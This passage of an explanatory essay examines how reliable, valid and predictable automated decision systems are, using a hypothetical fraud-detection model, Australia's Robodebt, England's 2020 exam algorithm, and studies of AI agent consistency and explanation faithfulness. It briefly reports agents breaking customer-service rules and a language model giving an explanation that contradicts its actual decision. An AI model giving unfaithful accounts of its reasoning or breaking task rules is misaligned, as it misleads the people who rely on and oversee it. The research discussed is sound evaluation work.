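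The German ruling concerned legal questions (*Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2010/2011*, 2012), but Fresz and colleagues report that legal scholars agree its conditions should also apply when directors use machine learning. Scholars disagree about how anyone could check the output of an opaque model. Some would accept lighter duties, such as learning the basics of how the system works and monitoring it regularly. Fresz and colleagues object that this moves the authority to decide from the person to the machine.

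Others argue that a director can check a model's output without an explanation, by comparing it with market knowledge, experience and intuition. Directors already check a human expert's opinion this way, since they cannot inspect the expert's thoughts either. Fresz and colleagues reply that a plausibility check examines the expert's report itself for false assumptions, missing information, contradictions and errors that a layperson can recognise.

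The pneumonia model supports their view. Suppose it rates a 30-year-old with asthma as low risk. A doctor who compares only that rating with experience may well accept it, since most 30-year-olds with pneumonia survive. The doctor can spot the mistake after seeing that asthma lowered the risk score. Fresz and colleagues concede that people have little besides prior knowledge to check a decision against, so comparing it with experience remains the main way to check it. People need to compare the model's reasons with experience as well as its result.

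An unfaithful explanation therefore defeats the check, because the director would be examining reasons that played no part in the output. Finding nothing wrong would only add to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence. Most current explanation methods do not guarantee faithfulness, so Fresz and colleagues suggest comparing several explanations of the same output, but they warn that all of them could agree and still be wrong. They also want an estimate of the model's confidence in the particular case, because good average accuracy does not show that the model is reliable in that case.

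### What the checker has to know

This kind of check can reveal a reason that contradicts common knowledge, as with asthma, or the case file. Maria's caseworker, for example, can compare "four late reports" with the postmarks. The check can also reveal an omission if the caseworker knows something relevant that the software never received.

A plausibility check is much weaker against errors that look sensible, because people who know a subject well can think of a reason for almost any pattern. In the 2015 pneumonia model, for example, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's activity and insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Both explanations are plausible, but Caruana and colleagues add that the second jump may be an artefact of the model, a possibility that a less careful reader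 would have missed.

A reviewer who checks decisions one at a time cannot see a pattern across thousands of them. If the software flags foreign-born recipients twice as often as others with similar files, each flag may still look reasonable to the caseworker who reads it.

Knowing the subject probably helps people judge an answer more than the format of the explanation does. In the false-trust experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants said whether they could solve each problem before seeing the answer. With no explanation, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly, against 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. Across all participants, the best type of explanation raised accuracy by less than 7 percentage points over the answer alone. The groups were small and rated their own knowledge, and the problems they knew may have been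 easier, but the difference is large.

Explaining the asthma rule, however, took more than subject knowledge. It also required knowing how hospitals treated the patients in the records. Similarly, someone at the benefits agency would need to know how a late report ends up in the database, and a mailroom clerk may understand that better than the fraud investigator.

The checker must also be independent of the people who want a particular answer. The ISION conditions require this of the adviser. Brugger (2016), in a note on an Austrian Supreme Court ruling, adds that the person asking must leave the result open, and that an opinion written as a favour excuses nobody. Software can fail this test as easily as a consultant can. The one-sided arguments in the false-trust experiment failed it because the instructions fixed the conclusion in advance. If the agency asks its software why Maria's flag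 is correct, it will get an answer whether or not she has done anything wrong.

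## What makes a decision system reliable

Reliability concerns all the software's flags together, as well as the files it never flags and nobody opens. A caseworker who checks Maria's file finds out only whether that one flag makes sense.

Engineers express reliability as a probability, namely how likely a system is to do its job without failing over a stated length of time and in stated conditions of use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The benefits agency would already struggle to define failure. If it counted only honest people wrongly flagged, software that flags nobody would never fail. Counting only missed frauds would create a similar problem, because software could avoid missing any by flagging everybody. The agency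 therefore has to count both errors and decide how much each one matters.

Accuracy, the figure vendors usually quote, is the share of cases a system gets right on a test set of past cases with known answers that the developers kept out of the training data. A system is consistent if it gives the same output whenever it receives the same file. It is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, for example when the agency redesigns its income form or a recession brings in recipients unlike the earlier ones. Validity is a separate property and means that the system measures or decides what it is supposed to.

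The points table described earlier is consistent because it will give Maria the same eleven points tomorrow as it does today. It would still be invalid if the mailroom caused most late reports. A test set might not reveal this flaw, since its "known answers" come from the agency's own records. If past investigators mainly looked into people who reported late, the agency will have found most of its fraud among them, and a model that flags late reporters will score well on the test.

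### One flag in four

Suppose that 2% of the agency's 100,000 recipients commit fraud. The software detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Committed fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 1,600 are right, which is 24.6%, or about one in four. The same result follows from the rates alone:

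P(fraud | flag) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.246

Honest recipients outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so a system that "detects 80% of fraud, with a 5% error rate" flags more honest recipients than fraudsters. Someone who hears only that description will probably expect most flags to be right.

The accuracy figure does not show this. The software correctly classifies 1,600 fraudsters and 93,100 honest recipients, so its accuracy is 94.7%. Software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate but catch no fraud.

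The share of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common fraud is among the people the software scores. With the same 80% and 5%, it changes as follows:

| Share of people who commit fraud | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 94% |

The result in the last row could easily appear in a sales brochure. Because fraud is rare, a developer may test the software on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest files, and could then truthfully report that 94% of flags were correct. When the agency used the same software, 25% of flags would be correct.

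A flag that is right one time in four is still useful. A flagged recipient is about twelve times as likely to have committed fraud as the average recipient, which is a good reason to read the file but a poor reason to stop a payment. How much harm the 4,900 wrong flags do therefore depends on whether the agency reviews files or stops payments. The agency could also raise the threshold to reduce wrong flags, but then it would miss more fraud. For half the flags to be right while the software still caught 1,600 fraudsters, it could wrongly flag only 1,600 people, or 1.6% of honest recipients.

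### Errors that fall on one group

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 80,000 of the recipients have steady earnings or none, and 20,000 do casual work with irregular pay. The fraud rate is 2% in both groups, and the software detects 80% of the fraud in each. But irregular pay causes more false alarms, so the software wrongly flags 10% of honest casual workers, compared with 3.75% of the other honest recipients.

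| | Steady or no earnings | Casual work |
|---|---|---|
| Honest recipients | 78,400 | 19,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2,940 | 1,960 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,280 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 14% |

The wrong flags still total 4,900 and the overall rate is still 5%, so nobody could detect the difference from the totals. But an honest casual worker is almost three times as likely to be accused.

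Differences between groups can remain even when error rates are equal. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of honest people in both groups, but fraud ran at 4% in one and 1% in the other, 40% of flags would be correct in the first group and only 14% in the second. An agency that reports only one measure of fairness is therefore choosing which inequality to leave out. It also needs to know the true fraud rate in each group, but its records may mostly reflect whom it investigated in the past.

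### How consistent and robust are AI agents?

A points table always gives the same result for the same case, but a system built on a language model can give different ones. Language models can also run agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. In February 2026, a group at Princeton University released a study of these agents, which it later revised to cover newer models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them.

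| Dimension | What it concerns | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs | Final outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change | Success after tool failures; after changes of data format; after rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it will succeed | Calibration; ability to tell successes from failures; a score that combines the two |
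| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

They count predictability as part of reliability, although a system can fail often and still fail in ways that people foresee.

The metric for consistent outcomes starts with *p*, the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. The task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

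and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five scores 1 on that task. So does one that fails in all five, because it at least does the same thing every time. Three successes out of five score only 0.04.

A consistency score distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. Two agents might both succeed in 60% of runs. One always solves the same 60% of tasks, so its consistency is 1, and an employer could give it those tasks and keep the others for staff. The other solves every task three times out of five, so its consistency is 0.04 and no task is safe to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request three times and denies the identical request twice. At a benefits agency, that would mean two claimants with the same circumstances could get different decisions.

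Robustness is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate. If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% when the experimenters reword the instructions, its score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. If a change improves the agent's success rate, the score is 1.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This score can be misleading because an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately. They exclude safety from the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging would hide rare disasters.

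Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a larger collection for general assistants. These questions require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. The second came from τ-bench, in which the agent plays a customer service worker who changes bookings and issues refunds under an airline's rules. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks and left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

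Each agent attempted every task five times, with random word choice turned off where the settings allowed. The experimenters also wrote five paraphrases of each request, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was. A language model, GPT-4o, read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

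Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because a customer service system gives the agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order.

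In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats but, surprisingly, several did much worse when someone reworded the request. This is a concern for an agency whose claimants write their own letters, because they may word the same request differently. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave better-calibrated confidence estimates. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong.

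As agents approach perfect accuracy, they have less room to be inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent is also consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Their own formula shows that accuracy limits inconsistency even before it is perfect. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.81, whereas one that succeeds in 60% can score anything from 0.04 to 1. Consistency is therefore not as independent of capability as they claim, and measuring it separately matters most for agents of middling accuracy. High accuracy does not ensure robustness in the same way, because an agent could be nearly perfect on a fixed set of requests and still fail when those requests are reworded.

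The evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 items, which cover little of what agents do at work and include no decisions about benefits. Each model ran in a single agent design per set, and a language model judged the safety results, which introduces its own errors. Still, the general finding that a rising accuracy score is weak evidence of more consistent behaviour gives an agency good reason to run its own cases several times before trusting an agent with them.

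How consistent a system needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant, because someone reads its work before it takes effect, but would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

### Measuring reliability after deployment

Tests before launch cover only the conditions the testers thought of. Pan and colleagues therefore treat a reliability claim as temporary. If the model, the data or the surrounding procedures change, whoever runs the system has to test the affected parts again.

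Once a system is in use, the deployer can track whether incoming cases start to differ from earlier ones, how often staff override the output, and how many incidents occur, weighted by severity. For agents that act by themselves, Pan and colleagues add the number of severe errors that monitoring missed, the burden of false alarms, the time it takes to detect and contain a failure, and the share of unsafe actions that a safeguard blocked before they had any effect. If the deployer records each failure and its repair, it can compare failure rates before and after the repair.

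A failure rate is the number of failures divided by how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from California on tests of self-driving cars between December 2017 and November 2019. Here, a failure means that the car left autonomous mode, which is much less serious than a crash.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
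| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | Down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | Down 14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many events but seven times the rate. Pan and colleagues report that no comparable public records exist for AI agents. Incident registries describe what went wrong, but they cannot yield failure rates because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed without incident.

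A benefits agency knows how many people it flagged, but it learns of errors mainly when someone complains. If one in ten of the 4,900 wrongly flagged recipients appeals, and all of them win, the agency will record 490 reversals among 6,500 flags. This suggests that 7.5% of the flags were wrong, when the true figure is 75%. The agency will have no record of the 400 frauds that the software missed.

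The remedy is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of files, whether or not anyone has complained. In 200 flagged files, the agency would find about 49 frauds, enough to show that most flags are wrong. Missed fraud takes more investigations to measure, because 1,000 unflagged files would contain only about four cases.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule simple enough to apply with a pocket calculator, with no machine learning. It began with pilots in 2015 and lasted until 2019. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes in detail how the scheme worked.

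Centrelink had long compared the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office with the earnings that recipients declared each fortnight. Each year, officers picked out the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records before deciding whether the person owed anything.

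Robodebt applied to 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the government later added more years. The department sent recipients a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the average in each fortnight. The difference became a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

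A hypothetical example shows the effect of averaging. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then stops work to study. For each of the remaining 13 fortnights, he receives a A$500 payment and truthfully declares no income. For simplicity, the example assumes that the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

- Averaged income: 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
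- Supposed overpayment: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty

He owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose case eventually ended the scheme, had a similar history. She worked full time for six months and claimed a student payment only after she stopped, but the department averaged her earnings over the full year.

The calculation was consistent, since the same figures always produced the same debt. The software around it had ordinary faults, such as sometimes deleting income that people had already declared or counting one employer twice because its name was spelled two ways. Fixing these faults would not have saved the scheme, because Australian law based each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight, and the calculation used an average instead.

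Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay hardly varies, which was true of few welfare recipients with earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and described the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with around 5% of those on unemployment or adult student payments and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Of the people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods in which it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

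Few recipients were in a position to correct the figures, although the government's defence was that they could. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and many letters went to old addresses. The department had advised people on its website to keep payslips for six months, yet its letters concerned earnings from up to five years before. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

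The low base rate of overpayments also made Robodebt less reliable. The Commission noted that a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the 20,000 files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money. It also found very little actual welfare fraud. Discrepancies had worked as a way to select the worst cases for review, but Robodebt treated them as proof of debt in the remaining cases.

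Someone could have discovered all this before the launch by comparing the averaged debts with the real ones in a few hundred files with complete payslips. The department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating its pilots. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, examined the business rules and was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound, even though software can follow its rules exactly when the rules are wrong.

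Evidence from actual cases also accumulated, as a tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove they were owed. The department recalculated the debts in those cases from other evidence but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them.

Government lawyers had also warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and stated, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would not change. The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. In 2018 an outside law firm reached the same view as the 2014 advice, and the department left the firm's opinion in draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised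 against it and as the government was settling Amato's case. The Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

In 2020 the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. These sums do not measure the scheme's error rate. Some recipients had been overpaid, since irregular earnings are hard to declare correctly, and nobody worked out how many or by how much.

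Compensation took longer. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a first class action settlement of A$112 million, which covered interest on the money, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million for the harm people had suffered. About 125,000 claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Claimants who chose an individual assessment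 will wait until at least mid-2028.

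## Whether people can predict what a system will do

Predictability here means that people can foresee what a system will do. The fraud software estimates what Maria has done, and it is predictable if she, her caseworker or the agency can foresee what it will do. This is separate from how well a system predicts people. A large neural network might be good at detecting fraud even though nobody can tell whom it will flag next. Robodebt made no forecasts, yet anyone who knew about the averaging could have calculated a recipient's supposed debt in advance, and could have said that it would be wrong for people with irregular pay.

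People in different positions need to foresee different things:

1. The deployer needs to know when errors are likely, so that staff can check those cases.
2. An observer, such as an auditor or a caseworker, wants to foresee the output for a new case.
3. The decision subject needs to know how a rule will apply to her early enough to act on it. Lawyers call this concern legal certainty.

A published points table would let Maria work out whether she will be flagged, but it would not help the agency tell which flags are mistaken.

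### When errors are likely

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting outputs into bands of similar confidence and calculating the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases, and subtract the result from 1.

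Good calibration does not guarantee that a system's confidence scores are useful. Suppose two systems each set the amount of a housing payment in 1,000 cases, and each gets 200 wrong. Staff have time to recheck only 250 cases, so they recheck those with the lowest confidence.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 250 checked cases | 50 | 160 |
| Share of checked cases that are wrong | 20% | 64% |
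| Errors among the other 750 cases | 150 | 40 |
| Share of unchecked cases that are wrong | 20% | 5% |

With system A, the staff could have picked 250 files at random and expected to find as many errors. If they correct every error they find, 150 wrong payments remain under system A and 40 under system B, even though both systems are equally accurate and require the same amount of work.

Both systems could be perfectly calibrated. System A might attach 80% confidence to every decision, and 800 of its 1,000 decisions are correct. System B might attach 36% to the 250 doubtful cases and about 95% to the rest. They differ in how well their confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, which statisticians call discrimination (unrelated to unfair treatment). The usual measure is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong decision in which the right one has the higher confidence,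 with ties counting as half. System A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and system B scores 0.84.

A system's confidence scores can also separate right decisions from wrong ones while being badly calibrated. If system B gave the doubtful cases 90% confidence and the others 99%, staff would still pick out the right 250 files. But a manager who believed the 90% figure would expect 25 errors among them instead of the actual 160, and might decide that checking them was not worth the money.

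Neither measure helps much when the answers used for testing are wrong. A fraud model's confidence could match the agency's skewed records perfectly and still mislead the agency about who commits fraud.

### Foreseeing the output for a new case

An observer can predict the result of a points table by working through it by hand. Nothing comparable is possible with a language model, so the observer has to rely on its past answers and perhaps on the explanations it gives for them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether such explanations help observers make predictions.

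They turned seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, into questions with two possible answers. A language model answered a question about one patient, for example, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then received a real case from the same data that differed in one or two features, and had to guess how the first model would answer it. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues did this for 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

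(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor improved from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and each of the 18 models' explanations helped on average. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

Explanations from a different model gave nearly the same benefit as a model's own. When Mayne and colleagues used an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, the gain for the Claude 4.5 family fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%. The largest drop in any family was 4.3 points. The difference appeared in all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own workings.

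Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would not swerve.

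Some of the remaining unpredictability is due to chance, since language models are not fully consistent. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would gain only 78%. The gain from the explanations was 36%, so chance accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The predictors were language models, so the study does not show how much a caseworker would learn from the same explanations. The gain also varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. The small gain on moral dilemmas is discouraging for decisions that require weighing one person's interests against another's.

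### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even someone who understood a model perfectly could not predict Maria's result before the agency chose which model to use. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models of nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same people.

Their smallest example has 100 cases and two yes-or-no facts about each. Suppose the benefits agency has 25 recipients with both facts, 25 with neither, 25 with only the first and 25 with only the second, and the fraudsters are those with exactly one. No rule that adds up weights for the two facts can sort all four groups correctly. The best such rules get three groups right, so they are 75% accurate. There are four of these rules, and each misjudges a different group. Accuracy gives the agency no reason to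 prefer one of them, but its choice determines which 25 people get the wrong result.

Marx and colleagues propose two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the deployer switched to any one competing model. They calculated both measures on criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica collected to examine COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Among models at most 1% less accurate than the best one, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was over 17%.

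They also prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the accepted loss of accuracy. The agency's fraud software misclassifies 5.3% of recipients. If it is the best available model and the agency would accept one percentage point more error, a switch could change at most 2 × 5.3 + 1 = 11.6% of results. That is still 11,600 people, more than the software flags. The limit is lower for more accurate models, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports this effect in medicine, where models with more capacity were more accurate and disagreed less.

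Models of similar accuracy may disagree much less in practice than they could in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied data from RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy and fairness, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, although they often weighted the facts differently. In theory, models that are wrong about a third of the time could agree in little more than half of cases. At least two of the 78 models disagreed about roughly 30% of people, most of them close to the threshold. Adding more models might raise that share, but could not lower it.

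People disagree about whether this makes decisions arbitrary. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls the problem a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from earlier legal and technical work. If one model refuses someone a loan and an equally accurate one would have granted it, the applicant has grounds to question whether the refusal was fair or objective. The bank can justify using a model, but it has no good reason for choosing this one over the other. Marx and colleagues conclude that the people affected should have a say in choosing the model and be able to contest its predictions.

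Every threshold has people just on either side of it, and human officials disagree about such cases too. Disagreement between models can also protect people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that job seekers usually apply to several companies. If one company's model wrongly rejects someone, another company's model may accept them, whereas a single shared model could reject them everywhere. This is a reasonable argument for variety in hiring, but it doesn't help Maria, who has only one benefits agency.

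Singh and Castillo instead suggest using the lowest risk score that any of the equally good models produces. The agency's equivalent would be to flag Maria only if every such model flags her. In the Catalan test, using the lowest score cut the share of people wrongly rated as likely to return to prison from 43% under single models to 28%, but raised the share of actual returners whom the models missed from 17% to 31%. Singh and Castillo accept the added risk to public safety because the person bears the harm when a model overstates the risk. An agency handing out extra help, rather than punishment, would have reason to flag Maria if any of the models flags her.

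Conflicting scores matter less if the people who see them make up their own minds. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a selective American university, using 19,545 applications from the 2022 admissions round. Two similarly accurate models rated each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10 and gave 73.2% of applicants different ratings. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's rating the admissions officers saw. Seeing the higher rating instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

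Lee and colleagues interpret this to mean that professional judgment compensated for the arbitrary differences. That is plausible, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error includes an effect of about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The university also had no cut-off and used the ratings only as a rough guide to which files to review early. At an agency that automatically stops payments when a rating exceeds a threshold, differences between models can directly change decisions.

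### When the model changes

The two admissions models differed only in their training data. One was trained on a single year of applications and the other on that year and the one before. When their ratings differed, the difference was usually one or two points out of ten. Any organisation that retrains its model annually makes a similar change, so the experiment also indicates how routine retraining can affect individual scores.

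*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) links multiplicity to predictive churn, the changes in individual results that follow an update, and warns that unstable predictions make it harder for people to plan. Advice based on the old model is especially likely to become wrong. Suppose Maria receives the letter telling her, correctly at the time, that two late reports instead of four would have kept her below the threshold. Over the next year she sends in only two late, but the agency retrains the model in the meantime, and under the new version two late reports are enough for a flag.

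Never updating a model is a poor solution, because an old model can become less accurate as circumstances change. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same files before switching, count the people whose results differ, and honour its earlier advice for a fixed period.

Developers can also make a guarantee that still holds after a system is retrained. Of the 43 facts that RisCanvi uses, 20 are fixed, such as a prisoner's age when the criminal activity began, and 23 can change, such as education. Singh and Castillo constrained their models so that progress on a changeable fact could never raise the score. A prisoner could rely on that without knowing any of the weights, and it would remain true in the next version if the developers kept the constraint.

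### England's 2020 exam grades

The pupils whom an algorithm graded in England in 2020 had no such guarantee. In March of that year, the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. They included A levels, which largely determine university places. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then had to produce grades without exams. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* sets out the method in 319 pages, and the exam board Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020) reduces it to a diagram. For A levels it worked roughly as follows:

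1. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved, and ranked all their pupils in each subject.
2. The model took the school's past grades in that subject, from 2017 to 2019.
3. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16.
4. It handed out the resulting grades in order of the teachers' ranking.

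Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils, and its adjusted past results give it one A*, four As, seven Bs, five Cs and three Ds. The pupil ranked fifth gets an A and the one ranked sixth gets a B, even if their teacher predicted an A for both.

Ofqual relied on past results because research suggested that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades. Teachers' predictions would also have raised the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, and some schools were more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils at the stricter ones. For classes too small for reliable statistics, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 data, it placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This is a lenient test, because a pupil can lose a university place by a single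 grade.

Ofqual shared information about the algorithm in stages. It consulted on the principles, then presented a broad outline on 21 July, according to *Comparing the awarded grades in June 2020 with other calculations* (2020), a paper from the school leaders' association ASCL. It published a long report on results day in August. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020 how have grades been calculated* (2020) found that this report gave "some (but not full) detail", and that the documents sent to schools to explain their grades raised more questions than they answered.

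More detail would have let schools check the calculation, but it would not have let a pupil change the result. The calculation used the school's past results, which came from other pupils, the pupil's own GCSEs, which were over, and rankings that teachers submitted in early June. Ofqual also ignored whether a school had been improving, because very few schools improve steadily from year to year. An ordinary exam grade is hard to predict too, but pupils know years ahead that their answers will decide it, so they can study. Pupils in 2020 had prepared on that basis, but Ofqual used a different method to decide their grades.

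The method kept the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, as the government had asked, so its results were predictable for the country as a whole but much less predictable for individual pupils. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England came down by at least one grade. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* records that, after a public outcry, Ofqual had the exam boards reissue the results, and pupils received their teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

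Ofqual could have foreseen which results would cause the most trouble. About 3.6% of the calculated grades differed from the teacher's by two grades or more, or some 26,000 results based on the previous year's A-level entries. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the UK Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the episode, calls the concern over such cases predictable. It found that the exam regulators had done little human review of individual results before release and had left problems to the appeals process.

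### Whether predictable systems are easier to game

Deployers often object that people will exploit any rule they can foresee, like the card fraudsters who learn to avoid round amounts. The exam regulators had a similar worry. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, they did not publish the full method in advance partly because they were concerned about how it would affect the grades teachers submitted.

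Secrecy did not keep those grades realistic. Ofqual found them generous overall, and almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. The ranking protected the system better, because a teacher who can give every pupil an A still can't rank every pupil first, even knowing exactly how the model works.

The harm from disclosure therefore depends on what people can do with the information. If Maria learns that late reports count against her and starts reporting on time, the agency gets what it wanted. A fraudster who learns the same thing can submit false reports on time, which makes the software less useful. Facts that are hard to fake, or that the agency can check against employers' records, are safer to disclose than habits a fraudster can change quickly. An agency could publish the duties that matter and how it treats people who miss them, while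 withholding the patterns it uses to detect organised fraud.

Teachers submitted their grades and rankings in early June 2020, about two months before results day. Ofqual was short of time and wanted to avoid alarming pupils, but the risk of gaming was no longer a reason to withhold the method, because publishing it could not influence what teachers had already submitted.

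## Whether people can intervene in a decision

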